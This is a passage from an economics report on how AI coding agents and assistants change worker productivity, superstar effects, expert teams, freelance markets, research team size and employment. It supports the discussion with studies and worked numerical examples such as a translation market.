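METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested similarly senior developers. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to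 save 24 percent of their time and afterwards still believed it had saved 20 percent. This is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much faster AI makes them.

Lack of practice may have been part of the problem. One participant who had used the main tool, Cursor, for more than 50 hours before the trial worked 38 percent faster with it, according to *Cursor makes developers less effective?* in The Pragmatic Engineer. But one person's result isn't enough to tell whether practice made the difference.

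METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in February 2026. Across more than 800 tasks, AI cut the time taken by an estimated 18 percent for the returning developers and 4 percent for the new ones. Both estimates are imprecise. The data fit anything from a 38 percent reduction in time to a 9 percent increase for the returning developers, and from a 15 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase for the new ones.

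The true savings were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants told METR that they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose AI cuts one task from 20 hours to two and another from ten hours to nine. The true saving is 19 hours out of 30, or 63 percent, but if the developer holds back the first task, the trial records a saving of only 10 percent.

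The second trial also provides limited evidence of how much developers differ in what they gain from AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of the data, estimates that AI made the group 6 percent faster overall and the developer who gained most 25 percent faster. These estimates give no sign of one person doing the work of several. However, the trial was most likely to miss the keenest AI users, who might have gained more.

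Larger studies avoid this problem by observing developers who choose their own tools, but they don't assign the tools at random. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had the tools. Their main measure was commits, sets of changes that a developer saves together.

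Autocomplete raised commits by 36 percent, while agents that write and edit code alongside the developer raised them by 109 percent. The least active quarter of developers had the largest percentage gain, but their starting output was close to zero. The table applies each group's percentage gain from such agents to its average starting output.

| Developers by earlier activity | Commits a week before | Gain | Commits a week after | Extra commits |
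|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least active quarter | 0.4 | 217% | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Second quarter | 1.5 | 113% | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| Third quarter | 4.2 | 79% | 7.5 | 3.3 |
| Most active quarter | 20.7 | 62% | 33.5 | 12.8 |

The most active developers went from producing about 52 times as much as the least active to about 26 times as much. But they also added 14 times as many commits as the least active did, so the gap between the groups grew from about 20 commits a week to 32. The falling ratio might suggest that AI reduces inequality between developers, but a colleague competing for a fixed amount of work might worry more about the growing gap, because the extra output comes mostly from people who already produced a lot.

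Activity is a rough guide to skill, since some inactive developers on GitHub are experts whose employers keep their code private. People may also adopt AI when they are about to get busy. Demirer and colleagues checked for this with Docker, a popular coding tool without AI, and found a lasting rise of 23 percent after developers adopted it. Even if busy periods explain all of that, most of the rise after developers adopted AI agents remains.

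AI agents working alongside developers raised the lines of code they changed by 741 percent, but pull requests (changes that a developer submits for colleagues to approve) rose by only 65 percent and software releases by only 20 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller increases to human bottlenecks, such as code review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other.

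In a simplified version of their model with a single stage, where code and review carry equal weight, output is

Y = (½X^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3)

where X is the amount of code and H is the human effort spent on reviewing it. If both equal 1, output is 1. If AI multiplies the code by eight and people review no more than before, output rises to about 1.26, and adding still more code hardly raises it further. A developer who writes eight times as much code therefore cannot take over the work of seven colleagues, unless someone or something else does the reviewing.

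Company data also show the extra reviewing. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, cites records on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that tracks software teams. Individual developers kept their gains, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster than those gains. If experienced engineers do most of the reviewing, part of the juniors' measured gain comes from shifting work to their seniors.

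At Microsoft, the gains went to the most junior and most senior engineers. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied the company's engineers from January to April 2026, when Microsoft gave them two agents, Claude Code and Copilot CLI. They used the output of engineers who never used either agent to estimate what the first adopters would have produced without the agents. The adopters got 24 percent more pull requests approved than estimated, and this gain didn't fade over the four months.

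Mid-level engineers completed about 21 percent more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one. Junior engineers and senior managers gained more. Gains followed a similar pattern by length of service, although employees in their first year may have improved partly because they were still learning the job. Engineers may also use agents more when their work is easier, so these comparisons don't prove that the agents caused the gains. Murphy-Hill and colleagues also note that they work for Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools.

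Juniors gained more from the agents but were slower to try them. In the same study, the most junior engineers had 13 percent lower odds of starting to use Copilot CLI in a given week than mid-level engineers. Engineers one level above the middle had about 22 percent higher odds than mid-level engineers. One developer suspected that juniors would use the tools less well because they "don't know what they don't know".

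Two other studies found that experienced workers gained more from AI. In one, a team that included the economist Frank Neffke trained a model to recognise AI-written code on GitHub. The team estimated that AI had raised programmers' output by 3.6 percent by the end of 2024 and that experienced developers benefited most, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. But less experienced programmers used AI more, as the team had reported in *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), an earlier version of the study.

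Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied Cursor's agent in data from tens of thousands of developers at about 1,000 organisations, according to LeadDev. The organisations approved 39 percent more pull requests once they had the agent. Developers accepted the agent's code 6 percent more often for each standard deviation of extra experience, according to Plushcap's summary. Experienced developers were also more likely to plan before asking for code, though RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* puts the difference at only 1.6 percentage points. Like the successful Kenyan entrepreneurs, they may be better at deciding what to do with the AI's output, although accepting code more often doesn't prove that the code was better.

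Estimates for the newest agents are much higher, but most come from weaker methods. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents had at least doubled each researcher's effective output, but some of his colleagues disagreed. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers' estimates had been in the first trial.

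The differences between people may have grown as well. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members using Claude Code. An AI model estimated how long each task would have taken without AI, and the time savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold. METR treats these figures as a loose upper limit, partly because people choose which tasks to give an agent. Running several agents at once may explain some of the larger savings. Epoch AI examined the public code of OpenAI's Codex and found that on a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced work that would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. These are the strongest hints so far that a few people can do several people's work, but they come from AI companies and researchers who use agents heavily.

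METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) returned to random assignment. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training an AI model run faster, some using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and others its older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours of human work to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Since everyone had AI, the pilot measures only the advantage of one model over another. But it suggests that gains from the tools of 2023, or even early 2026, are a poor guide to what workers can now do.

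### Why a larger gain for novices can mean fewer novice jobs

Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Mahdi Hosseini, who study how AI affects employment, accept that AI narrows gaps between people doing the same task, but they don't think it follows that AI will make workers more equal. Workers in a trial all do the same task, whereas in a law firm a first-year associate drafts memos while a partner looks after clients and plans legal strategy. AI can do much more of the associate's work than of the partner's. If researchers asked associates and partners to draft the same memo, the associates might gain more from AI, yet the firm could then have partners get their memos from AI instead of from associates.

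A trial that gives workers a tool also cannot show an employer's decision not to hire. As Lichtinger points out, the participants already have the work, and the researchers measure how well they do it. If their employer later cancels a vacancy because AI has made the team fast enough, the person who would have filled it does not appear in the data. Lichtinger and Hosseini therefore used employment records, and found a sharp fall in junior employment at firms that adopted AI. A trial could study hiring by giving AI to some firms and not others, but the main trials of support agents, consultants and developers compared people or tasks within the same organisations.

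Employers also have to reorganise work before individual gains affect the number of jobs. Rinehart describes a trial with 7,137 workers at 66 firms, where those who used an AI tool spent 31 percent less time on email but about as much time in meetings as before. They could change how they handled their own messages, but not how their colleagues worked. In the Slovak trial, a simulation suggested that the bank could raise output by more than 7 percent by moving employees to tasks that better matched AI's strengths, a gain that a trial does not measure if everyone stays in the same role.

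Even when juniors and seniors do the same work, AI can raise novices' productivity most and still reduce the number of jobs open to them. Suppose a support centre has 100 agents, and AI raises novices' output enough to increase the total by 14 percent. If customers send the same number of enquiries, about 88 agents can handle them. If 30 agents leave in a normal year and the centre replaces them with beginners, it now needs to hire 18 beginners instead of 30, a 40 percent drop, without dismissing anyone. In Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study, the AI assistant also made agents less likely to quit, which would leave even fewer openings.

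The novices' gain could also help them, as Autor and Thompson's argument about newcomers implies, if the centre hires cheaper beginners in place of veterans. This is less likely in a law firm, because a first-year associate with AI still can't take over a partner's clients.

A large gain for novices may also mean that AI is doing most of the task. In their review, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that some gains may come from "passive pasting", in which people hand in the AI's answer unchanged. An employer then has to ask what the novice adds. In the table's made-up example, AI working alone would write a report worth 68 points out of 100.

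| | Without AI | With AI | Gain from AI | Added to AI working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 40 | 70 | 30 | 2 |
| Expert | 80 | 85 | 5 | 17 |

A trial would find that the novice gained six times as much as the expert. But an employer who can already get a 68-point report from AI alone would pay little for the novice's two extra points and more for the expert's 17. To measure what each worker adds, researchers would need a third group of reports written by AI alone, in addition to those written by workers with and without the tool.

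In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) studied 54 students who built a website. Some used a coding agent that edited their code, while the others used a chatbot and either wrote the code themselves or adapted its suggestions. The agent helped students finish the first task, but they understood their code less well and were no better prepared to extend it without the agent. A beginner who relies on an agent in this way might contribute little beyond what it produces, and may also learn fewer of the skills that would make them worth employing later.

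In the example of the 68-point report, the novice's loss would be indirect if the expert used AI to write the reports, and direct if clients were satisfied with what a chatbot wrote for them. A trial could produce the same scores in both cases.

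## Whether the strongest workers take over their colleagues' work

Even if novices gain most from AI in trials, customers could move to the best workers once those workers can serve more people. Sherwin Rosen's 1981 article *The Economics of Superstars* explains how a new technology can have this effect. Work can also concentrate among experts who spend their time helping others, because AI may let one expert give the help that used to require several.

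### Rosen's superstars

In some occupations, people who are only slightly better than their colleagues earn many times as much. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) sets out the two conditions that Rosen's explanation requires. First, one person's work must be able to reach a large market. Any number of people can watch the same film, but a plumber can fix only one sink at a time. Second, customers must be unwilling to accept a larger amount of ordinary work in place of good work. For example, two concerts by someone else don't make up for missing a Taylor Swift concert. American actors at the 90th percentile of pay earn 4.2 times as much as the median actor. For truck drivers, who serve one customer at a time, the ratio is 1.4.

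Suppose a thousand towns each have one comedian and a hall with 300 seats. An evening with the best comedian is worth $10 to a viewer, an evening with the second-best is worth $9.90, and evenings with the others are worth a little less. Each comedian fills the local hall and charges what the show is worth.

Then a new technology lets any comedian broadcast to all 300,000 viewers at no extra cost, and each viewer watches one show an evening. The second-best comedian would rather charge almost nothing than have no audience. Viewers value the best comedian's show 10 cents more, so the best comedian can still charge just under 10 cents and keep every viewer.

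| Takings per evening | Best comedian | Second-best | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halls only | $3,000 | $2,970 | Slightly less |
| Broadcasting | About $30,000 | Nothing | Nothing |

After broadcasting begins, the best comedian earns the gap in value multiplied by the size of the audience. In the halls, a 1 percent better act would have added $30 an evening. Broadcasting adds $27,000 without any improvement in the act, and a comedian who is 1 percent worse earns nothing. In this example, audience size therefore affects the best comedian's earnings far more than talent does, although the best comedian still needs a small lead.

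The strongest workers don't take over their colleagues' work if two weaker workers can replace one strong one. A firm that needs 100 pages typed can hire one fast typist or two who are half as fast, so the fast typist can charge at most twice as much as either of them. Felix Koenig, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University, made this point to the American Economic Association for *Testing the "superstar hypothesis"* (2023). He added that comedy is different, because two mediocre comedians are much less rewarding than one good show.

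Koenig (2021), in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, uses a version of Rosen's model in which each theatre hires one entertainer. The theatre's revenue is

Y = p × (s × t)^(1/c)

where s is the size of the theatre, t is the entertainer's talent, p is the price and c reflects how costly it is to produce on a large scale. Because size and talent multiply each other, the largest theatre has most to gain from the best entertainer and outbids the rest. Television lowers c. Halving c squares every pay ratio between entertainers, though nobody's talent has changed. An entertainer who earned 1.5 times as much as a colleague now earns 2.25 times as much, and one who earned ten times as much now earns a hundred times as much. Mid-paid jobs become rarer as the stars take more of the audience, and entertainers who can earn more elsewhere leave the trade.

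Rosen assumed that stars are at least slightly better than their rivals. Adler (2005), in *Stardom and Talent*, disputes this and notes that economists disagree about how talent relates to success in the arts. If audiences choose stars for their fame, equally good performers can lose work too, and improving their act may not win it back.

### What television did to American entertainers

Koenig tested the model on the arrival of television in the United States. Successful entertainers had performed live for a few hundred people at a time, and television made their audiences roughly ten times larger. Early stations filmed most shows live near their antennas, so each new station could create stars in its area. Koenig used census data from 1940 to 1970 on actors, athletes, dancers, musicians and other entertainers in 722 local labour markets, and applied difference-in-differences to compare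 places that got stations with places that never did or had not yet.

This comparison would mislead if stations opened where entertainers were about to prosper anyway. That is less likely because the government had ranked places for stations by fixed characteristics such as population. In 1948 the Federal Communications Commission, which licensed the stations, found an error in its model of how far signals travelled and stopped issuing licences for four years, so places that were next in line had to wait. If those places had been about to produce more high-earning entertainers even without television, the increase should have appeared during the wait, but it didn't. New stations also didn't raise the number of top earners among local doctors, engineers and managers.

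A local television station doubled the share of entertainers who earned enough to be in the top 1 percent of all American earners, from about 4 percent to about 8 percent. The number between the 95th and 99th percentiles rose by about half, although the data are also consistent with no change. Fewer entertainers earned between the 25th and 90th percentiles, and more were on low pay.

One local star was Korla Pandit, an organist who pretended to be Indian and played on a Los Angeles station. Television gave him many more viewers, but after the videotape recorder was invented in 1956, a recorded show could play anywhere. Filming moved to national centres, and national stars took the local stars' viewers. Pandit tried to become famous nationally and failed, and by the 1960s he was reportedly teaching piano and playing at mall openings. By 1970, places with early stations no longer had more top-earning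 entertainers than other places.

Koenig measured job losses in every area that received a television signal, since viewers there could stay at home instead of going to a local show. Employment of entertainers fell by about 13 percent, but the estimate is imprecise, and the data are consistent with a fall of anywhere from about 1 to about 22 percent. There was no detectable fall in areas that would have received a signal without the licensing freeze.

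Entertainers moving to places with television stations explain at most a quarter of the rise in top earners. Koenig found television stars of 1950 in the 1940 census and estimated that roughly 60 percent were already in the best-paid tenth of earners.

This is close to a pure case of indirect displacement, because human entertainers still did the work that audiences paid for. It shows that a technology that lets the best workers serve more people can put their colleagues out of work. But the technology was extreme, because a live broadcast takes a comedian no more effort for a million viewers than for a hundred. Even so, most entertainers kept their jobs.

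### Experts who can help more people

Most professionals cannot use the same work for many clients. A lawyer's advice on one contract, for example, is of little use to the next client. But they can still reach more clients by leaving routine cases to others and handling only the hard ones. Luis Garicano introduced a model of such teams in 2000, and he and Esteban Rossi-Hansberg later used it to study pay. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) added AI to the model. Autor teaches this model in his MIT lecture.

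Each worker in the model attempts one problem in a given period and can solve a share z of such problems alone. When stuck, the worker asks an expert, who spends a fraction h of the period on the question whether or not the expert knows the answer. One expert can therefore support

n = 1 / (h × (1 − z))

workers. If each question takes half the period and workers can solve 60 percent of problems alone, an expert can support five of them. An AI assistant that lets the workers solve 80 percent alone doubles that to ten, as does one that halves the time the expert spends on each question. A trade with 100 such workers then needs ten experts instead of 20. The workers keep their jobs and the weaker experts lose theirs, or go back to routine work.

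AI agents that do the routine work themselves may reduce the number of cases an expert can handle. A law partner whose associates solve 80 percent of problems alone can support ten of them. If the partner replaces them with agents that solve only 60 percent, each agent passes on more problems and the partner can support only five. The partner may still earn more, because the agents cost less than associates. Ide and Talamàs show that when AI can solve only the problems a routine worker can, the strongest experts support smaller teams and weaker experts may support larger ones. When AI can solve the problems an expert can, every remaining expert supports a larger team.

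Ide and Talamàs compare AI that works alone with AI that only advises. They assume people's knowledge is spread evenly, from those who can solve no problems alone to those who can solve all of them. Each question takes half a period. The table shows pay calculated from their formulas, with the value of a solved problem set to 1. The basic AI can solve 42.5 percent of problems and the advanced AI 85 percent.

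| | Pay of the person who knows least | Pay of the person who knows most |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| Basic AI that works alone | 0.27 | 2.00 |
| Basic AI that only advises | 0.43 | 1.56 |
| Advanced AI that works alone | 0.43 | 2.00 |
| Advanced AI that only advises | 0.85 | 1.24 |

Basic AI that works alone lowers the pay of the least knowledgeable people because, as in Autor's account, they compete with it and lose access to the best experts. Those experts gain because they can use their knowledge to solve problems for many cheap AI agents.

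In the model, AI that only gives advice is free, because there is more computing power than advice requires and the computing power has no other use. With this advice, a person who could solve no problems alone can solve as many as the AI can, and keeps the full value of the solutions. The best experts lose more as the advice improves.

Advanced AI that works on its own helps the least and the most knowledgeable people. Those in the middle who know exactly as much as the AI lose, because an employer can get the same work from a machine.

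The model assumes that there is always more work to attempt, so nobody becomes unemployed, and workers who lose out get lower pay or a more junior role. Ide and Talamàs also consider a world with so much computing power that work runs short. Everyone who knows less than the AI is then unemployed, while the most knowledgeable people keep handling the problems that AI cannot solve. If AI could solve every problem, the most knowledgeable people would be worse off too.

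Most evidence that teams work this way predates AI. Garicano and Hubbard studied American law offices in *Earnings Inequality and Coordination Costs*. Between 1977 and 1992, lawyers' earnings became much more unequal, and the number of associates per partner changed in ways that suggest coordination had become easier. Much else changed in American law in those years, so this supports the model but doesn't prove it. For AI, Ide and Talamàs cite research in investment banks, where junior analysts have less contact with senior partners because AI does tasks that used to involve the juniors. This fits basic AI that works alone, but they call the evidence anecdotal.

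### Whether AI extends reach or makes quality cheap

Researchers at leading AI companies fit Rosen's conditions well. Epoch AI estimates that the stars earn more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues, who earn around a million dollars a year. A better training method can improve a model that close to a billion people use. Hiring more researchers does not make up for a lack of good ones, because computing power limits how many experiments a company can run. In Epoch AI's illustration, a company can run ten large experiments at a time. A star learns something useful from three of them, and a very good researcher from two. Adding a second very good researcher helps little, because that person mostly learns the same two things.

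Epoch AI expects the pay gap to grow as research comes to consist of managing many AI agents, because researchers with experience and good judgement would then direct far more work. It also gives other reasons for the gap: star researchers know the results of expensive experiments that rivals have not run, many of them manage teams, and companies that believe they are in a race will pay a great deal for a small lead. None of these figures is evidence that other researchers have lost their jobs because of the stars.

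In most trades, AI lets the best workers serve more customers but also improves their rivals' work. The premium for being best, like the best comedian's takings, is the gap in value between the best worker's output and a rival's, multiplied by the number of customers. If AI lets the best designer serve three times as many customers but halves that gap, the premium rises by half. If the gap shrinks to a quarter of its original size, the premium falls by a quarter.

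Customers may also be able to use AI directly. Suppose a free program produces a show worth $9.95 to each viewer. The best comedian can charge only 5 cents, and the second-best can't attract anyone at any price. This is direct displacement, because the second-best loses customers to AI, not to the best comedian. The best comedian also earns less.

AI also does less to increase the number of customers most workers can serve than television did for performers. Developers have to spend time reviewing the code AI writes for them, and a designer who takes on twice as many clients has twice as many designs to check. The exception is work that people can copy freely, such as an app, but small teams could already serve millions of customers with an app before AI.

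The strongest workers may take over less of their colleagues' work when jobs require a wider variety of skills. In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026) simulated a freelance platform where AI agents bid for jobs and earned ratings. When agents could take many jobs at once, the best-rated ones could win most of the work. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every agent gets the same amount and 1 when one agent gets everything, was 0.70 when all jobs needed the same skill. It was 0.24 when there were 64 separately rated skills, because agents could specialise. A person who runs many AI agents could also take many jobs at once, but clients on real platforms judge people by more than ratings and price.

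Evidence from Beijing suggests that AI has lowered the price employers pay for expertise. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) finds that exposure to AI benefited workers with little education. The benefit shrank as education rose and became a loss for people with a master's degree or higher. The study also describes a crowding effect, in which more people enter exposed fields than new demand can absorb, and wages fall even though each person produces more. However, education is only a rough guide to who is best in a trade, since the most sought-after designer in the city may not have a degree.

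### What happened on freelance platforms

Freelance platforms are a good place to look for superstar effects because clients can see sellers' ratings and choose a different seller for every job. Hiring there also reacts quickly. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, a summary by researchers who studied the platform Upwork, points out that conventional employment statistics may miss AI's early effects.

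*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) uses the work histories of about 80,000 freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, freelancers who wrote, edited or proofread got 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2 percent less than those in less affected occupations. The image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, which came out earlier in 2022, affected different people, but freelancers in design and art had similar losses of 2.1 percent of jobs and 5.2 percent of earnings.

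If the strongest freelancers were taking their rivals' clients, they should have done better than the rest. Hui and colleagues measured strength by past earnings, number of jobs, performance, hourly rate and the skill that past jobs required. Strength didn't protect freelancers by any of these measures, and there were signs that the best lost more than average. The 2023 version of their study suggested that AI might narrow the gaps between workers. That fits the idea that AI makes work of decent quality cheap, as does Siddiq and Zhang's finding that Upwork clients came to care more about price and less about experience.

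The fall in the average number of jobs also suggests that much of the loss was direct. Clients placed fewer writing jobs with the group as a whole, probably because some used ChatGPT themselves. If star writers had only taken jobs from other writers on the platform, the average would have stayed the same.

However, the study includes only profiles that were active in April 2023. If weaker freelancers had closed their accounts, their losses would be missing from the data and the best freelancers would look worse off by comparison. The study also ends five months after ChatGPT's release, long before AI agents could complete whole projects.

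Another early study, *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023), found larger losses. It estimates that ChatGPT cut the monthly value of transactions in affected work by 31.5 percent. Clients reduced their demand at once, but freelancers left the market slowly and in smaller numbers, so more of them competed for each job. The study suggests that they stayed because AI made the work quicker, which made it worthwhile despite the added competition.

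Ole Teutloff and colleagues found that novices lost the most in some kinds of work. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that demand fell by 20 to 50 percent for work that AI can replace, such as writing and translation, and rose by 24 percent for machine learning work, which AI complements. But demand for novices fell across the kinds of work that AI complements.

If demand for a kind of freelance work grows while demand for novices falls, experienced freelancers may be doing the novices' share as well. Indirect displacement would produce this pattern, but so would clients doing the easy parts themselves with AI and posting only the hard parts. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to track whether individual clients who stopped hiring novices gave the same work to someone more experienced or stopped buying it.

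The results for top freelancers and novices are compatible if they depend on how much AI can do without an expert. When a client can get a usable article from a chatbot, a good reputation gives a writer little protection. A client who wants a machine learning system still needs someone who can tell whether it works, and may prefer to pay for experience.

Freelancers who use AI do not generally seem to think it benefits them overall. Hasan interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, and of the 21 who used AI, 13 said it was replacing tasks, jobs or demand for people like them. One graphic designer said that a logo that used to take three to five days now takes AI at most 15 minutes and that many people are losing their jobs as a result.

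Competition may also make it harder for freelancers to become experts. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) argues that they increasingly learn what they need to stay in work in the short term instead of building skills over years. They use AI to organise their learning but don't trust it as their main teacher. If the argument is right, freelancers who were already experts when AI arrived may face fewer new rivals over time, leaving clients fewer experts to choose from.

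### Research teams

A scientific laboratory resembles the teams of experts and helpers, since a leader chooses the questions and judges the results while other members write code, collect data and run experiments. *AI and the Research Team* (Fourie, 2026) models what happens when AI takes over a growing share of the members' tasks. With AI, research is cheaper, so the leader can attempt more of it, but each piece of research needs fewer people.

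The output of the laboratory in Fourie's model is

C^(1 − β) × X^β

where C is the leader's judgement, X is the amount of work the laboratory carries out and β, which lies between 0 and 1, is how strongly output responds to more work. Doubling X less than doubles output, because the leader has less attention for each project. If AI could in principle do all the members' tasks, the number of members peaks when AI's share of those tasks reaches

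s* = (β − r) / (β × (1 − r))

where r is the cost of having AI do a task divided by the cost of having a member do it. With Fourie's benchmark values, β = 0.6 and r = 0.1, the peak comes when AI does about 93 percent of the tasks. The table applies these values to a laboratory that starts with ten members, and compares the result with a laboratory whose budget cannot grow.

| Share of members' tasks done by AI | Members if the laboratory expands as in the model | Members if the budget stays fixed |
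|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 22 | 9 |
| 93% | 65 | 4 |
| 98% | 42 | 2 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Growing to 65 members would take about 15 times the original budget, which few funders would provide. If the budget is fixed, the team shrinks from the start, as Furman expects of the Council of Economic Advisers. In both cases one leader ends up directing AI alone, but the expanding laboratory first goes through years of extra hiring. Fourie's calculation also keeps members' wages fixed, although a laboratory that wanted six times as many researchers would probably have to pay them more.

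So far researchers have found more signs of teams growing with AI than shrinking. Fourie cites work by Hosseinioun, Uzzi and Fosse in which scientists' use of AI is associated with larger teams, and a study by Hao and colleagues in which scientists who adopt AI publish more and lead projects earlier. AI may not be the reason they lead earlier, because ambitious scientists may be quicker both to adopt AI and to become leaders. In mathematics, however, one person directing AI can already finish work that used to need collaborators. In January 2026 an AI system produced a computer-checked proof that settled a problem posed by Paul Erdős.

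Fourie's own data show no clear change in either direction. He followed 2,279 research leaders through 36,186 preprints (papers released before journal review) and compared leaders whose work is mostly physical, such as laboratory experiments, with those who work mostly on computers. Up to December 2025, the number of authors per paper had not changed detectably more for one group than for the other. A provisional extension to June 2026 gave the same result.

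The data probably end too soon to show much. In a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026, only 20 percent regularly used coding agents, and use had begun to surge in late December 2025. Teams usually form well before their papers appear. The number of authors is also an imperfect measure of a team, because a laboratory can grow by running more projects with the same number of people on each.

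Fourie predicts that teams in algebra, number theory and theoretical computer science will be the first to shrink, because their work needs no laboratory or fieldwork. His median estimate, which allows for slow adoption, is that team size will peak in the middle of 2028, with a 90 percent chance that the peak falls between about May 2027 and August 2029. This assumes that scientists eventually give AI all the tasks it can do. If they stop at between 80 and 100 percent of those tasks, there is about a 50 percent chance that team size peaks. If they stop below 80 percent, teams do not shrink in the model.

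## Whether demand grows enough to keep everyone employed

In Fourie's model, a laboratory with a growing budget hires more people as AI improves, while one with a fixed budget shrinks from the start. A trade's budget is what its customers choose to spend. If AI makes the work cheaper and customers buy enough extra, nobody has to leave. The extra amount they must buy is simple to calculate, but it changes when only some of the workers have AI.

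### When AI helps every worker

Suppose a hundred translators each translate ten pages and earn $200 a day. If their pay is the only cost and they compete for clients, a page costs $20, and at that price clients order a thousand pages a day. Then AI raises every translator's output by half, to 15 pages. A translator who charges $13.33 a page now earns the same $200, so competition pushes the price down to that level.

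The general rule comes from the economist James Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*. If each worker produces A units and earns a wage of w, a unit costs w/A. The number of workers the trade needs is

L = D(w/A) / A

where D is the quantity that customers buy at that price. When A rises, each unit takes less labour, but the price also falls, which raises D. If output per worker rises by a factor g and the price elasticity of demand is e, customers buy g^e times as much. Each worker makes g times as much, so employment changes by the factor

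g^(e − 1)

For the translators, g is 1.5.

| Elasticity | Pages ordered a day | Translators needed | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,225 | 82 | −18% |
| 1 | 1,500 | 100 | None |
| 2 | 2,250 | 150 | +50% |

Clients' spending pays the translators, so employment rises only if clients spend more. Their spending stays at $20,000 a day if the elasticity of demand is 1, but rises to $30,000 if it is 2, which pays for fifty more translators.

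The elasticity determines whether jobs grow or shrink, and a larger productivity gain makes the change larger. If AI tripled output per worker instead, employment would fall by 42 percent at an elasticity of 0.5 and triple at an elasticity of 2. Bessen points out that faster progress creates jobs faster in a trade with elastic demand, contrary to the common view that rapid change is always more dangerous.

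These results assume that the price falls in proportion to the rise in productivity. If translators' pay makes up only half the price of a page, and project managers and office rent account for the rest, the same gain lowers the price by 17 percent instead of 33 percent. Even at an elasticity of 2, clients then order only 44 percent more pages, and employment falls by 4 percent. If a translation agency keeps the whole gain as profit, the price stays at $20 and a third of the translators lose their work.

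In *Automation and Jobs*, Bessen (2017) checked the assumption that firms pass savings from higher productivity on to customers, using two American industries. In cotton textiles, output per hour rose almost exactly in proportion to the ratio of wages to prices for more than a century. The same was true in steel until 1974, when the rising cost of energy and materials broke the link. A software company or law firm with few rivals may pass on less of its savings than a cotton mill did.

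People must also remain necessary to the work. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) gives the example of analysts who use software to produce ten reports. If the software becomes twice as efficient, output rises to 13.3 reports when software is a poor substitute for the analysts and to 14.8 when it is a good one. The firm produces more in the second case, but the analysts are worse off because the firm can meet further demand by buying more software.

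### When AI helps only some workers

Now suppose that only ten of the hundred translators have AI. Together they produce 150 pages a day, and clients want 850 more. The other translators still produce ten pages a day each. If they can earn $200 a day in another job, they will leave the trade rather than accept less than $20 a page, so clients have to pay $20 to get those 850 pages. The ten translators with AI have little reason to charge less, because they can sell everything they produce at that price.

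The price therefore stays the same, and clients still order a thousand pages. Eighty-five peers are enough to translate the remaining 850, so the other five lose their work. This happens whether the elasticity is 0.5 or 5, because the price hasn't changed. In general, if n workers get a tool that multiplies their output by g, then n × (g − 1) peers lose their work. The same rule gives the twenty lost jobs in case A.

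Once there are about 67 AI-assisted translators, they can fill all the orders by themselves. They have to compete with one another for clients only after that point, and the price then begins to fall.

| Translators with AI | Price of a page | Translators without AI | Total employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | $20 | 85 | 95 |
| 40 | $20 | 40 | 80 |
| 67 | $20 | 0 | 67 |
| Everyone who wants to be a translator | $13.33 | 0 | 82, 100 or 150 |

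The three totals in the last row are for elasticities of 0.5, 1 and 2. A trade with elastic demand can lose a third of its jobs while a tool spreads and still end up larger than it began. The new jobs may not go to the people who left, since they may have settled into other work by then. The AI-assisted translators' advantage is also temporary. They earn $300 a day while their peers keep the price up, but once it falls to $13.33, they earn $200 again and clients get most of the benefit.

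How long the decline lasts depends on how quickly other workers in the trade catch up. Anyone can start using a chatbot, so an advantage that comes from access to one may last only months. If the advantage comes from years of experience directing AI agents, peers might take much longer to match it.

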